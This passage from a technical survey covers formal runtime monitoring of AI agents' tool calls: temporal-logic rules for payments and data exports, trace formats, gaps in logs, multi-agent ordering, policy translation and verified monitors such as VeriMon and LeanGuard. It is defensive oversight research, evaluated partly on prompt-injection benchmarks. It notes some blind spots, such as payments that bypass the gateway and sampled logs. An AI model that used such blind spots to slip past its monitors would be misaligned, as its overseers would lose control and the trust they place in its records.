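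Kekatos and colleagues also labelled 54 tool names by hand. The corrected script assigned exactly the right type to 47 of them (87.0 per cent). With other plausible classifications, the rules flagged between 69.0 and 79.9 per cent of successful AgentDojo attacks and between 26.0 and 43.9 per cent of harmless runs. An operator with a few dozen tools can avoid most of these errors by classifying each tool by hand, but has to repeat the work whenever somebody adds or renames a tool.

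### Rules that use data

The researchers then tested two rules that use the values in the trace. The first flags a payment only if the recipient doesn't appear in earlier account data:

`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

The second does the same for emails to addresses that don't appear in a directory entry, such as that of a calendar participant or the sender of an earlier message.

| Tasks | What the rule flags | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
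|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | A payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace | Any outgoing data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | An email to an unknown address | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Adding the recipient's history removed almost half of the false alarms in banking, but the new rule missed about a tenth of the attacks that the cruder rule had caught. Because the table covers only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless workspace runs, a second comparison of the rules used harmless runs from all the available models. Adding the history changed the verdict in 75 of 700 banking runs and 37 of 1,376 workspace runs, and every change removed a false alarm.

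The improvement was smaller for the whole set of rules. Together, the two refinements cut the share of harmless runs that set off at least one rule only from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, because many still triggered other rules. A known recipient is also weaker evidence than an approval. R1 would reject an unapproved payment of 18,000 euros to a regular supplier, but the known-recipient rule would accept it.

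An attacker can falsify recorded provenance, so the trace has to bind each value to its actual source.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event should have twelve fields. The table shows how the example rules could use them.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | The time windows in R1, R2 and R3 |
| `actor` | Whether a human or the agent gave an approval |
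| `tool`, `action` | Which basic statement is true at the event |
| `object` | Which record the agent exported or which payment it made |
| `recipient`, `source` | Where data or money goes, and where a value came from |
| `approval_id` | Which approval a payment relies on |
| `session_id` | Which events belong to the same session |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the ticket is open (R4) and logging is on (R5) |
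| `trust_domain` | Whether the monitor may rely on the source |

The three collections record tools and actions, and some of their runs identify objects and recipients. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, states before and after each call, and trust domains. Kekatos and colleagues consider these fields easy to record, because the software that runs the agent has the information at the time of each call.

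The list has no separate field for amounts, although the researchers want approvals to cover an exact recipient and amount. To check R1, an operator would have to add one, include the amount in `object`, or keep the call's arguments.

### Gaps and the verdict "unknown"

Even with a good format, crashes and lost messages can leave gaps in the trace. *Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, uses the term "partial monitor" for one that can't distinguish between two different runs. If the log omits the amount of an approval, for example, a run in which a human approved 1,800 euros looks the same as one in which they approved 18,000 euros. The system's designer can record more or weaken the rule until the monitor can detect every violation of it. A weaker R1 would require some approval of the payment, whatever the amount.

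For temporary gaps, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) adds a third truth value, "unknown". "False and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true, because the missing information can't change either result, but "true and unknown" is unknown. The paper covers only future operators, but the same truth tables work for R1, since "once" amounts to a long "or" over earlier events.

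Suppose the log has a gap from 20:00 to 22:00. An approval given in that gap would still be valid when the agent makes payment B at 26:00, so the monitor has to return "unknown". If the gap ran from 00:40 to 01:40 instead, payment B would violate R1 regardless of what the gap hid, because any approval from that hour would have expired by 26:00. That gap wouldn't affect payment A either, because its approval is logged at 00:30.

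Basin and colleagues prove that a definite verdict remains correct when missing information arrives later. A monitor that treats missing events as if they never happened lacks this guarantee. It would report payment B as a violation, then have to withdraw the report if a delayed message showed an approval at 21:00.

The trace must also show where events are missing. If the gateway numbers its events consecutively and the monitor receives numbers 8 and 9, the monitor has missed nothing the gateway sent between them. A payment that bypasses the gateway gets no number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence.

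"Unknown" differs from "open", the verdict for a run that hasn't ended. Waiting may settle an open verdict, but settling an unknown one requires a better record of the past. Chai and Schlingloff's *System Monitoring with a Five-valued LTL* uses five truth values to cover both an unseen future and an inaccurate observation. Herd, Kelly and Stolle's logic allows finer degrees of doubt by giving each basic statement amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which could suit a judgement such as whether a customer's message amounts to consent.

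Two logs can also conflict. The gateway's log may include payment B while the bank's log doesn't, perhaps because the bank rejected the transfer. The operator can declare one log authoritative for each type of event or treat the disputed event as unknown. For R1, the bank's log is probably better evidence that money moved, and the gateway's log is better evidence that the agent tried to move it.

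An auditor can still check part of a policy against an incomplete log. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a method that checks whatever the current log can settle, reduces the policy to the part that remains, and repeats the check as the log grows. Its logic can express the rules on transmitting health information in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, including subjective conditions that a log can't settle. With the two-hour gap, R1 would reduce to whether a human approved 2,400 euros for payment B between 20:00 and 22:00.

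*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes strong compliance from conditional compliance, which depends on assumptions about events missing from the log. Payment B would be conditionally compliant, on the assumption that the missing approval exists. An audit report should state this assumption, because readers could not tell it from the word "compliant" alone.

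A gateway has to act even when the verdict is unknown. Under R1, refusing the payment is safer, since the agent can ask for approval again. If it is unclear whether the agent has sent the notification under R2, sending a second one does little harm.

### Several agents at once

A complete log can still be misleading when several agents work in parallel. Bollig illustrates this with a team of coding agents. The TestRunner tests a proposed change to a program, a second agent checks the change's security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The required tests pass, and the result reaches the Committer. A later test fails, but the Committer decides to merge while the message about the failure is still on its way.

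A single log ordered by sending time lists the failure before the merge. A monitor reading it would report that the Committer merged a change after a failed test, although the Committer could not have taken the failure into account. Bollig's Causal Past Logic (CPL), published in May 2026, uses only the events visible to the deciding agent: its own earlier events, the sending of every message it has received, and everything that could have influenced the senders by the time they sent those messages.

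In CPL, a guard is a condition that an agent's software checks before it chooses a branch or repeats a loop. A guard can inspect the agent's own variables and the latest visible event of any other agent, including selected variables stored there. It can also use "previous" and "since" along the other agent's history up to that event. The Committer's guard includes these two conditions:

`@TestRunner.candidate = candidate`

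`@TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)`

The first condition requires the latest visible test result to be for the version that the Committer is about to merge, much as R1 requires an approval of the same payment. The second requires that the tests have passed and that the TestRunner has recorded no failure since, as far as the Committer can see. If the Committer can't see any TestRunner events yet, both conditions are false and it doesn't merge.

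In the example, the guard allows the merge even though a test has failed. No guard can use a message that hasn't arrived, so an operator who wants every test to finish first has to make the Committer wait for the results. An auditor may need both the order of events in the merged log, which shows that faulty code was merged, and the causal order, which shows that the Committer had no report of the fault.

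To evaluate guards, each agent keeps a vector clock, which counts how many events of every agent are visible to it. It also stores the truth value of each subformula at every other agent's latest visible event, along with the variables that the guards need. Every message carries this information, and the receiver copies anything newer than what it has. With 10 agents and 20 subformulas, each agent stores about 200 bits of truth values plus the variables and counters, and only the counters grow as the run continues.

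The method assumes that agents influence each other only through these messages. If the TestRunner wrote its result to a shared file and the Committer read it there, the clocks would not reflect the connection. The twelve-field format has no field for the messages an agent had received before it acted, so a team of agents would also need to record these. Bollig has built a prototype but hasn't yet evaluated it on realistic workflows.

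### The cost of logging and the EU AI Act

Srikumar and Nguyen warned in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (July 2026) that logging everything an agent does becomes impractical. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would cost too much, and the records are spread across companies that don't share them. They recommend logging in more detail where the risk is higher and adopting a common trace format with built-in privacy protections.

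Checking temporal rules requires only a small part of this material. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and each event takes 500 bytes, the log grows by 5 megabytes a day, or less than 2 gigabytes a year. Running the monitor also takes little compute or memory. In Kekatos and colleagues' tests, MonPoly processed between 52,000 and about 800,000 events per second, with at most 14 megabytes of memory. Full prompts, documents and model outputs take much more space, so an operator could keep them for a shorter time or only for high-risk work.

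Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams save money by logging, say, one packet in a thousand. Random sampling would make a monitor unreliable for temporal rules, such as one that requires approval before each payment. If the log kept one event in ten, the monitor would miss about nine in ten unapproved payments. Of the approved payments left in the log, about nine in ten would look like violations because their approvals would be missing. The operator can safely leave out whole types of event that no rule mentions, but has to keep every event of the remaining types.

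Reviewing alarms may cost more than storage. The five generic rules raise false alarms on almost 300 of every 1,000 harmless runs, and someone would have to look at each of those runs. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend using these rules only to select runs for human review, and advise against using them to block calls.

For some agents, logging is also a legal duty. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness would generally count as high-risk, but the example agent, which handles customer tickets, probably wouldn't. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify that the operator of a payment agent must record amounts or approval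 identifiers.

The duty was meant to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

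## Turning a written policy into formulas and checking it

A monitor can evaluate a formula correctly on a complete trace and still mislead an auditor if the formula differs from the agreed policy. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and treats each gap between these levels as a substantial difficulty. The proof burden of a verdict is everything that someone must prove, check or assume before the verdict counts as audit evidence. It starts with translating the English policy into formulas. No proof can fully cover this translation, because an English sentence has no exact meaning to compare the formula with.

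### Eight readings of R2

R2 reads, "After exporting a customer record, notify the data officer about it within 60 minutes." Whoever writes the formula has at least three choices to make.

If the agent exports record 7 twice, one notice might cover both exports, or each export might need its own. The formula used so far, `G ∀r (export(r) → F{≤60 min} notify(r))`, accepts one notice for both. To require separate notices, the log has to give every export an identifier e:

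`G ∀r ∀e (export(r, e) → F{≤60 min} notify(r, e))`

A large export can also take a while, so the hour could be counted from its start or its end. If the log records both events, the trigger in the formula is either `start(r)` or `end(r)`.

The agent might also announce an export beforehand. The word "after" suggests that this doesn't count, but an operator who only wants the data officer to know might accept it. The formula would then be:

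`G ∀r (export(r) → (O{≤60 min} notify(r) ∨ F{≤60 min} notify(r)))`

For each choice, a short trace separates the two readings. No further notice follows in any of the traces.

| Choice | Trace | Satisfied if | Violated if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared or separate notices | 03:00 first export of record 7; 03:20 second export of record 7; 03:40 notice about the first export | One notice can cover both | Each export needs its own |
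| Start or end of the export | 03:00 export starts; 03:40 export ends; 04:20 notice | The hour runs from the end | The hour runs from the start |
| Advance notice | 02:50 notice; 03:00 export | Advance notice counts | Only later notice counts |

The choices are independent, so they produce eight different formulas. If exports take no time, the example run violates all eight, because the notice about record 9 is late under every reading. The operator therefore couldn't tell which reading they had chosen by replaying that run.

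Adopting the stricter reading helps with two of the choices. An agent that sends a separate notice for every export also complies if one notice would have been enough, and an agent that always notifies afterwards complies whether or not advance notice counts. But neither way of measuring the hour is stricter than the other. If an export runs from 03:00 to 03:40 and the agent sends its only notice at 03:10, it complies if the hour runs from the start of the export. If the hour runs from the end, it complies only if advance notice counts.

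If formulas φ and ψ are written in a suitable language, a solver can automatically search for a trace on which they disagree, which is one that makes `(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)` true. The operator then only has to decide whether the agent in that trace did what the policy requires, which is much easier than comparing formulas.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar comparison for rules in the Common Expression Language, which many systems use for short conditions. In its example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an AI agent tries to shorten it by mentioning production only once. Without brackets, `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443` also allows port 443 outside production, because `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||` ("or").

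### How often automatic translation is right

LLMs can draft the formulas, and two 2026 projects tested this with Cedar, the policy language that Dogwood extends. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) compared generated policies with independently compiled reference policies for 200 cases. Policies that an LLM wrote directly allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 132 cases (66 per cent). With the AutoCedar system, the same LLM produced matching policies in 178 cases (89 per cent).

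AutoCedar has the LLM translate each sentence into a short condition, which a reviewer approves or rejects. AutoCedar uses the approved conditions to calculate which requests the final policy must allow and which it must refuse. The LLM then writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis tools check it against these limits. If the check fails, the LLM receives a description of the failure, with a counterexample if there is one, and tries again.

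The reviewer also settles ambiguities. In a policy for a music app, "The producer may also download any track" could allow downloads by both producers and band members, or only by band members who are also producers. If the text leaves unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide.

The later checks can't correct a misreading that the reviewer has approved. In the music app, someone might translate "band members" as anyone with the role "band member", which would let members of any band download the album. All later checks would use this definition, so the policy would pass them. The reviewer can also be an LLM, in which case no person has confirmed what the policy means.

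AutoCedar found a passing policy for all 221 tasks in another benchmark, which supplied the formal target for each one. The 89 per cent figure is more relevant to operators, who have to start from English.

Vatsa and colleagues also used requirements from healthcare, education and conference management to produce 316 test requests. AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of them correctly (85 per cent), compared with 109 (34 per cent) for direct generation. Most of AutoCedar's failures were requests that its vocabulary couldn't express. Direct generation could express 253 of them but decided most of those wrongly.

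These results are for rules that don't involve time. A translation of R2 also has to get the trigger, the time window and the window's direction right, so accuracy may well be lower for temporal formulas.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of its rules by hand. In the new pipeline, one LLM writes Cedar rules, Cedar's tools reject invalid or contradictory ones, and an LLM judge compares the rest with the original text. Mondl's team also added rules from the earlier team's software because the policy text didn't contain them.

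Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the translated policy. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the policy blocked 253 of 259 on ordinary tasks and all 99 on adversarial tasks. These figures don't show that the translation is accurate, though Mondl and colleagues present them as a strong result. A single rule that forbade every change would have blocked all of these runs.

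The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to get confirmation and to restate who the patient is before making a change. Both depend on earlier steps in the conversation, which Cedar doesn't store. Unless the surrounding software supplies a record of those steps, such rules can block changes even when the agent has done what they require. Mondl and colleagues list temporal rules as future work.

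### Clauses that depend on judgement

One rule in the medical policy requires that the agent's access be for patient care. A formula can test whether a field in the request contains "patient care", but if the agent fills in the field, the test shows only what the agent wrote. Clauses such as "take reasonable care" or "escalate if the customer seems distressed" have the same problem, because no recorded event establishes whether they were satisfied.

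R2 also contains a small judgement. A notice that reads "an export took place" might not count as a notice about record 9. The operator could have a person or an LLM decide whether each notice is adequate, and record the decision as an event. The formula would then handle the timing:

`G ∀r (export(r) → F{≤60 min} ∃n (notice(n, r) ∧ adequate(n)))`

The deadline must also allow time for the decision, because the formula requires both statements to be true at the same position. The verdict is only as reliable as the judgement, so an audit report should state who made that judgement.

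Alternatively, the operator could require every notice to include the record number, the time and the recipient. This is easy to check, but it changes the policy, because a notice could contain all three and still be misleading. The person responsible for the policy should therefore approve the substitution. If no acceptable substitute exists, the audit report should list the clause as unmonitored.

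### Testing whether a new policy allows too much

Long-running agents often need new permissions during a run, such as access to another service. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces formal methods for checking such changes in OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolated environments. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's policy prover checks whether the permissions in a policy, including those that come from service providers, stay within the boundaries the operator sets.

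The basic containment query compares a proposed policy with the maximum that the operator would accept:

`∃x (candidate(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x))`

The query is true if the candidate policy allows some request x that the maximum policy refuses. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Z3, can search for such a request. These solvers handle formulas about data such as numbers and text.

Suppose the maximum policy lets the agent only read customer records through a web service, but the candidate policy allows any type of request to the same address. The solver would find a request that the candidate allows and the maximum policy doesn't, such as one that changes record 7. If the candidate allowed only reading, the solver would report that no such request exists. The check covers every request in the model, including those that someone writing a test suite might not think to try.

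The result covers only the routes to the data that the model includes. A candidate policy that refuses everything also passes, although the agent couldn't work under it. AutoCedar therefore checks the policy against requests it must allow as well as requests it must refuse.

The same query works for temporal policies, with traces in place of requests. If R1's window were extended from 24 to 48 hours, the solver would search for a trace that satisfies the new rule and violates the old one, such as one where the payment comes 30 hours after the approval.

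### Conflicts, redundant rules and rules that never apply

A rule set is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all its rules. This is a weak test for agent policies, because an agent that does nothing satisfies R1 to R5. A more useful query also requires the agent to do some work, such as exporting a record and making a payment above 1,000 euros.

Some rules conflict only in certain situations. Suppose the operator adds rule R6 to limit how many messages the data officer receives: "Send no more than five notices in any 60 minutes." The agent can comply with both R2 and R6 on most days. But if it exports six records at 03:00, it must send six notices by 04:00 and may send only five. At 03:00, R2 and R6 are both still open, but no continuation satisfies both.

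A solver can find such conflicts by searching for a prefix that violates no individual rule but has no compliant continuation. People then have to decide what the policy should be. They could allow one notice to cover several records, forbid the agent to export more than five records an hour, or let R2 override R6, much like the rule priorities in AgenticRei. AutoCedar also sends conflicts between requirements back for review, although Cedar would resolve them automatically in favour of the prohibition. In a large rule set, isolating the smallest conflicting groups helps, as ContrAgent does for its contracts.

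A rule is redundant if the other rules imply it. A solver tests this by looking for a trace that satisfies the other rules and violates the one in question. For example, R1 makes the rule "no payment above 5,000 euros without approval in the last 24 hours" redundant. The extra rule does no harm while R1 is unchanged, but if somebody relaxes R1 for regular suppliers, large payments to them will still need approval.

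Deleting redundant rules can remove useful information, though. R2 implies the same rule without a deadline, so a redundancy check would flag the version without one. But an auditor needs that version to tell a late notice from a missing one.

A rule holds vacuously if it is true only because its trigger never occurs. R3 holds vacuously on any run without an unapproved payment, and an auditor might misread "satisfied" as evidence that the agent reports its mistakes. An audit report should therefore give the number of triggers with each verdict, such as "two exports, one late notice" for R2.

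A rule can also be vacuous on every run. If R2's formula refers to `export` but the log records the tool call as `download_record`, and nobody has mapped one name to the other, the rule can never fail. Searching old logs for each rule's trigger is an easy way to find such mistakes.

Automatic vacuity checks can wrongly flag contrary-to-duty rules as useless. If R3 applied only to payments above 1,000 euros, its trigger would always violate R1. A checker that considered only runs that comply with R1 would then flag R3, even though R3 exists for the runs that don't comply. The checker should test R3's trigger without assuming R1.

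### What a solver can decide

Most of these checks reduce to satisfiability, the question of whether any trace makes a given formula true. For LTL and LTLf, this problem is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it using memory polynomial in the formula's length. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case, but many practical rule sets are far from it.

Satisfiability is undecidable for first-order temporal logic in general, so no program can correctly determine, for every formula, whether some trace satisfies it. A formula can describe the run of any computer program, with one event for each step and the contents of memory as data in the events. If the formula also requires the program to stop eventually, some trace satisfies it exactly when the program stops. A general satisfiability checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in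 1936.

Monitoring rules is easier than checking them for conflicts because the monitor evaluates the formula only on one given trace, which contains finitely many values. An operator can therefore monitor rules with MonPoly even if no tool can fully check them for conflicts in advance.

Tools that analyse rules avoid undecidability by restricting the language or the search. Cedar leaves out history, and its symbolic compiler can decide whether one policy contains another in the part of the language it supports. ContrAgent's formulas use fixed tests without the quantifier "for every". The 2022 work on early verification of legal compliance keeps "for every" but searches for satisfying traces only up to a size limit.

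Any conflict a bounded search finds is real, but if it finds none, one may still exist beyond the bound. For example, a search limited to two customer records would miss the conflict between R2 and R6, which needs six records.

### Proving a rule for traces of any length

Proof by induction can cover traces of every length. Sistla and colleagues use it in Tether, whose policies are written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

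Tether gives each file a label, for example on the scale Public, Internal, Sensitive, Secret. It also keeps a label for the agent's context, which covers everything the agent has read. Actions change the labels as follows:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The context's label rises to the file's label, if that is higher |
| Write to a file | The file's label rises to the context's label, if that is higher |
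| Copy a file | The copy gets the source's label, or the label of its new folder if that is higher |
| Upload a file | No change |

In Sistla and colleagues' example, a rule allows the agent to upload only Public files. The agent first uploads a Public report. It then copies a Sensitive inventory over the report and tries to upload the report again with the same command. Tether blocks the second upload because the report is now labeled Sensitive.

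To verify a policy, the user describes a bad state, such as Secret data in the agent's context, and asks whether any permitted sequence of actions can lead to it. For a policy that refuses to let the agent read or receive Secret data, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. At the start, the context's label is no higher than Sensitive.
2. Suppose this is still true after n actions. Only reading a file or receiving data from the network can raise the context's label, and the policy refuses both if the data is Secret. The label is therefore still no higher than Sensitive after n + 1 actions.
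3. By induction, it never rises above Sensitive, however long the run lasts.

Realistic policies need longer proofs. Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy with 24 rules and proved seven such invariants for it, including that Secret data never leaves the local network. An LLM tries to write either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a sequence of permitted actions that ends in the bad state. Lean checks the result, so a mistake by the LLM can't make a false claim pass as a theorem. If the LLM finds neither within its budget, we still don't know whether the invariant holds.

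They also proved some properties of the policy language itself. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal. A policy can require another policy, and no rule added elsewhere can then bypass the required one, so an auditor who has approved the required policy doesn't have to recheck it when somebody adds permissions elsewhere.

The proofs take the initial labels as given. If nobody labels a new file of customer data as Secret, the theorem still holds, but the agent may read the file. Choosing the labels is part of translating the written policy and needs the same review as the formulas. Tether's state also has no clock, so its proofs can't cover the 24-hour limit in R1 or the 60 minutes in R2.

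## Proving the monitor correct and its verdicts checkable

Even if R1's formula expresses exactly what the operator meant, the monitor that evaluates it may contain bugs. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues found two bugs in MonPoly by running it on randomly generated formulas and logs. One made MonPoly report a violation at a position after the end of the log. The other was in a heavily optimised part of the code and gave wrong results for some formulas of the form `φ ∧ ¬(ψ S φ)`. The auditor therefore needs a reason to believe that the monitor computed its verdict correctly.

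### The theorem and the induction for "since"

A monitor should report a violation exactly when the trace violates the formula. It must therefore be sound, meaning it raises no false alarms, and complete, meaning it misses no violations. Neither property is enough alone, since a monitor that never reports anything is sound and one that flags every event is complete.

For a run in progress, the theorem also has to deal with events that haven't happened yet. Schneider and colleagues prove a version for their own monitor, VeriMon. In terms of violations, it says:

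- **Soundness:** if VeriMon reports a violation at some position after reading a prefix, every trace that starts with this prefix has that violation.
- **Completeness:** if every trace that starts with a prefix has a certain violation, VeriMon reports it after reading that prefix or a longer one.

The words "or a longer one" matter for rules such as R2, whose verdicts must wait for later events. The proof assumes that time stamps keep increasing, so if the log stopped at 05:00, the theorem wouldn't guarantee a report about record 9.

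A verdict also has to be final. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) proves that once one of its monitors reaches a verdict, neither further events nor the passing of time can change it.

The correctness proof for `φ S ψ` is short if the formula has no data or time window. The monitor for such a past-time rule keeps one bit, s, which starts at 0 and is updated at each event by `s := ψ ∨ (φ ∧ s)`. The proof must establish that after event i, s is 1 exactly when `φ S ψ` is true at position i.

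1. At position 1, `φ S ψ` can only be true if ψ is true there, because there are no earlier positions. The old value of s is 0, so the update gives s the value of ψ.
2. Suppose the claim is true at position i − 1. By definition, `φ S ψ` is true at i if ψ was true at some position j, no later than i, and φ has been true at every position after j up to i.
3. If j = i, this only requires ψ to be true now.
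4. If j is earlier than i, φ must be true now, and `φ S ψ` must have been true at i − 1. By assumption, the old value of s records whether it was.
5. The formula is therefore true at i exactly when ψ is true now, or φ is true now and the old s was 1. This is what the update computes.

To handle data and time windows, VeriMon replaces the bit with tables, as MonPoly does. Each table corresponds to a time at which ψ was true and contains the values for which φ has been true ever since. The induction has the same structure, but it has to show that every table contains exactly the right rows after each event. "Until" is harder because VeriMon can't give a result immediately, so the proof also has to describe the partial results VeriMon stores while it waits.

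### VeriMon

Schneider and colleagues wrote their proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step. This guards against mistakes in the argument, which do occur. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm whose correctness claim was later found to be flawed.

The definitions and proofs take about 3,000 lines, and Isabelle generates a working monitor from them in about 2,800 lines of OCaml code. The proof covers every log and every formula that VeriMon accepts, so nobody has to repeat it for a new rule or run. An auditor can check the February 2026 edition of *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2026) by running Isabelle.

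The theorem depends on a definition of each operator, about one line long, which someone has to read. If the definition of "since" had its two parts reversed, as in the Maris gloss, the proof could still succeed, but it would be about the wrong operator.

The first version of VeriMon used simple data structures and processed about 4,000 events per second on one formula, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later verified a faster version in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. It can also compute totals, which are necessary for monitoring spending limits.

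An operator who prefers a faster monitor can also use a verified one to test it, by running both on the same sample of logs and investigating any difference. Schneider and colleagues found the errors in MonPoly this way. They also found three kinds of discrepancy in DejaVu, all in formulas that compare values. Such tests can't show that a monitor is free of errors.

### Verdicts with certificates

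Another approach leaves the monitor unverified but requires each verdict to come with a certificate, which is a proof that the verdict is correct for that trace. A separate checker tests each step of the proof and rejects the certificate if an error in the monitor has produced a wrong verdict, so the auditor doesn't accept it.

*Computer Says No* (Francalanza and Cini, 2020) develops such proofs for LTL. Its rules derive both satisfactions and violations from a prefix, and a monitor can reuse unfinished derivations when the next event arrives. Francalanza and Cini prove that the rules are sound but only partly complete, so some settled verdicts have no derivation. They also intend the proofs to show engineers which part of a long formula failed and at which event.

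*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, presents WhyMon, a monitor for rules with data and time windows. WhyMon has about 4,500 lines of unverified OCaml code. Its checker has another 1,700 lines, which Isabelle generated from 6,400 lines of definitions and proofs. The checker is smaller than the monitor, but verifying it took about twice as many lines as verifying the first version of VeriMon.

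A certificate for R1 at 26:00 would contain these steps:

| Step | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent pays 2,400 euros for B at position 9 | The event there is `pay(B, 2400)` |
| 2 | The amount is above 1,000 euros | 2,400 > 1,000 |
| 3 | The 24-hour window contains positions 4 to 9 | It starts at 02:00; position 3 is at 00:30 and position 4 at 02:00 |
| 4 | None of these positions has `approve(B, 2400)` | Their events are `pay(A, 1800)`, `export(7)`, `notify(7)`, `export(9)`, `notify(9)` and `pay(B, 2400)` |
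| 5 | `O{≤24 h} approve(B, 2400)` is false at position 9 | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | At position 9, R1's condition fails for p = B and a = 2,400 | Steps 1, 2 and 5 |
| 7 | The trace violates R1 | Step 6, because one exception refutes "always" and "for every" |

The checker must compute the window in step 3 from the time stamps rather than accept the monitor's list of positions, because a faulty monitor could leave out the position with the approval. Step 2 would need extra work in WhyMon, whose published language can test whether a value equals a constant but not whether it is larger. The logging software could add an event such as `large(B, 2400)`, but then the auditor would have to trust that software to compare the amounts correctly.

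If R1 also required an approver m from the log, step 4 would have to show that no possible person had approved the payment. There are infinitely many possible names, but the same proof works for all of them because the window contains no approval of B. WhyMon groups such values and stores one proof for each group. In one of Lima and colleagues' examples, an author publishes a file whose only approval is ten days old, although the limit is seven days, and a single proof covers every possible manager.

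### Costs on long traces

Lima and colleagues compared WhyMon with MonPoly on a log of about 5 million positions. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds, about 15 times as long as MonPoly, which took 1 minute and 10 seconds. The first VeriMon was about six times slower than MonPoly in its own test, but the formulas and logs differed, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable. WhyMon also does more work, because it produces a proof for every combination of values at every position, including those that comply.

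The monitor's speed hardly matters for a single agent. At the speeds in these tests, VeriMon and WhyMon would each check a day's 10,000 tool calls in under three seconds.

The size of the certificates may matter more. A certificate showing that a payment complied with R1 needs only the matching approval, but one showing that a payment had no approval needs an entry for every event in the 24 hours before the payment, about 10,000 for this agent. If R1 had no time window, that second certificate would have to cover the whole log.

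An agent's operator could save time by running a fast monitor on the whole log and producing certificates only for the violations it reports. These certificates would protect the operator from false alarms but wouldn't show that the monitor had found every violation. To check that, the auditor needs either certificates for the compliant events as well or a monitor with a completeness proof. A verified monitor therefore seems better for screening long logs, and certificates are most useful for the few verdicts that people are likely to dispute.

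### LeanGuard

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applies the verified approach to a gateway that accepts or refuses an agent's tool calls. Like Tether, the system is written in Lean, and its proofs cover the gateway's decisions.

LeanGuard's policies use three temporal operators, PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. Each can have a time window and a scope, which limits it to events about the same user, conversation or resource. A policy for R1 could use ONCE with a 24-hour window to require that, for any payment above 1,000 euros, a human has approved that payment and amount. R4 needs SINCE. R2 and R3 refer to the future, so LeanGuard can't express them directly, though it could refuse other calls while a notification is outstanding.

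A policy has permits, requirements and forbids. LeanGuard accepts a call only if at least one permit applies, the call meets every applicable requirement, no forbid applies, and the evaluation produces no errors.

The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed, meaning that it refuses a call if the data needed to judge it is missing or malformed. For example, if a payment request reaches the gateway without an amount, LeanGuard treats this as an error and refuses the payment. If it instead treated "the amount is above 1,000 euros" as false, R1 would require no approval and the payment would go through.

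LeanGuard also records each accepted call before the tool runs, so two transfers sent at the same moment can't both use the same single-use approval. Such double use appears to be possible in Dogwood.

Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of each policy separately from the program that evaluates it, using LeanLTL, an existing Lean library for linear temporal logic. They read the history from the newest event to the oldest, so that looking into the past becomes looking ahead. ONCE becomes "eventually", SINCE becomes "until", and PREVIOUS becomes "next". Their main theorem is that, for every formula and history, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the reversed history satisfies the LeanLTL formula. They extend this result to the whole decision, including the treatment of errors.

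Lean checks all these proofs when someone builds the policy, so no call has to wait for a proof. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on an unproved step or a non-standard assumption.

The policies for τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, contain 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. An LLM-based tool drafted the Lean policies from the written ones, and people corrected the drafts. Sankar and colleagues used one template with eight rules for DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, but they also needed reviewed descriptions of 199 tools.

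### LeanGuard's results

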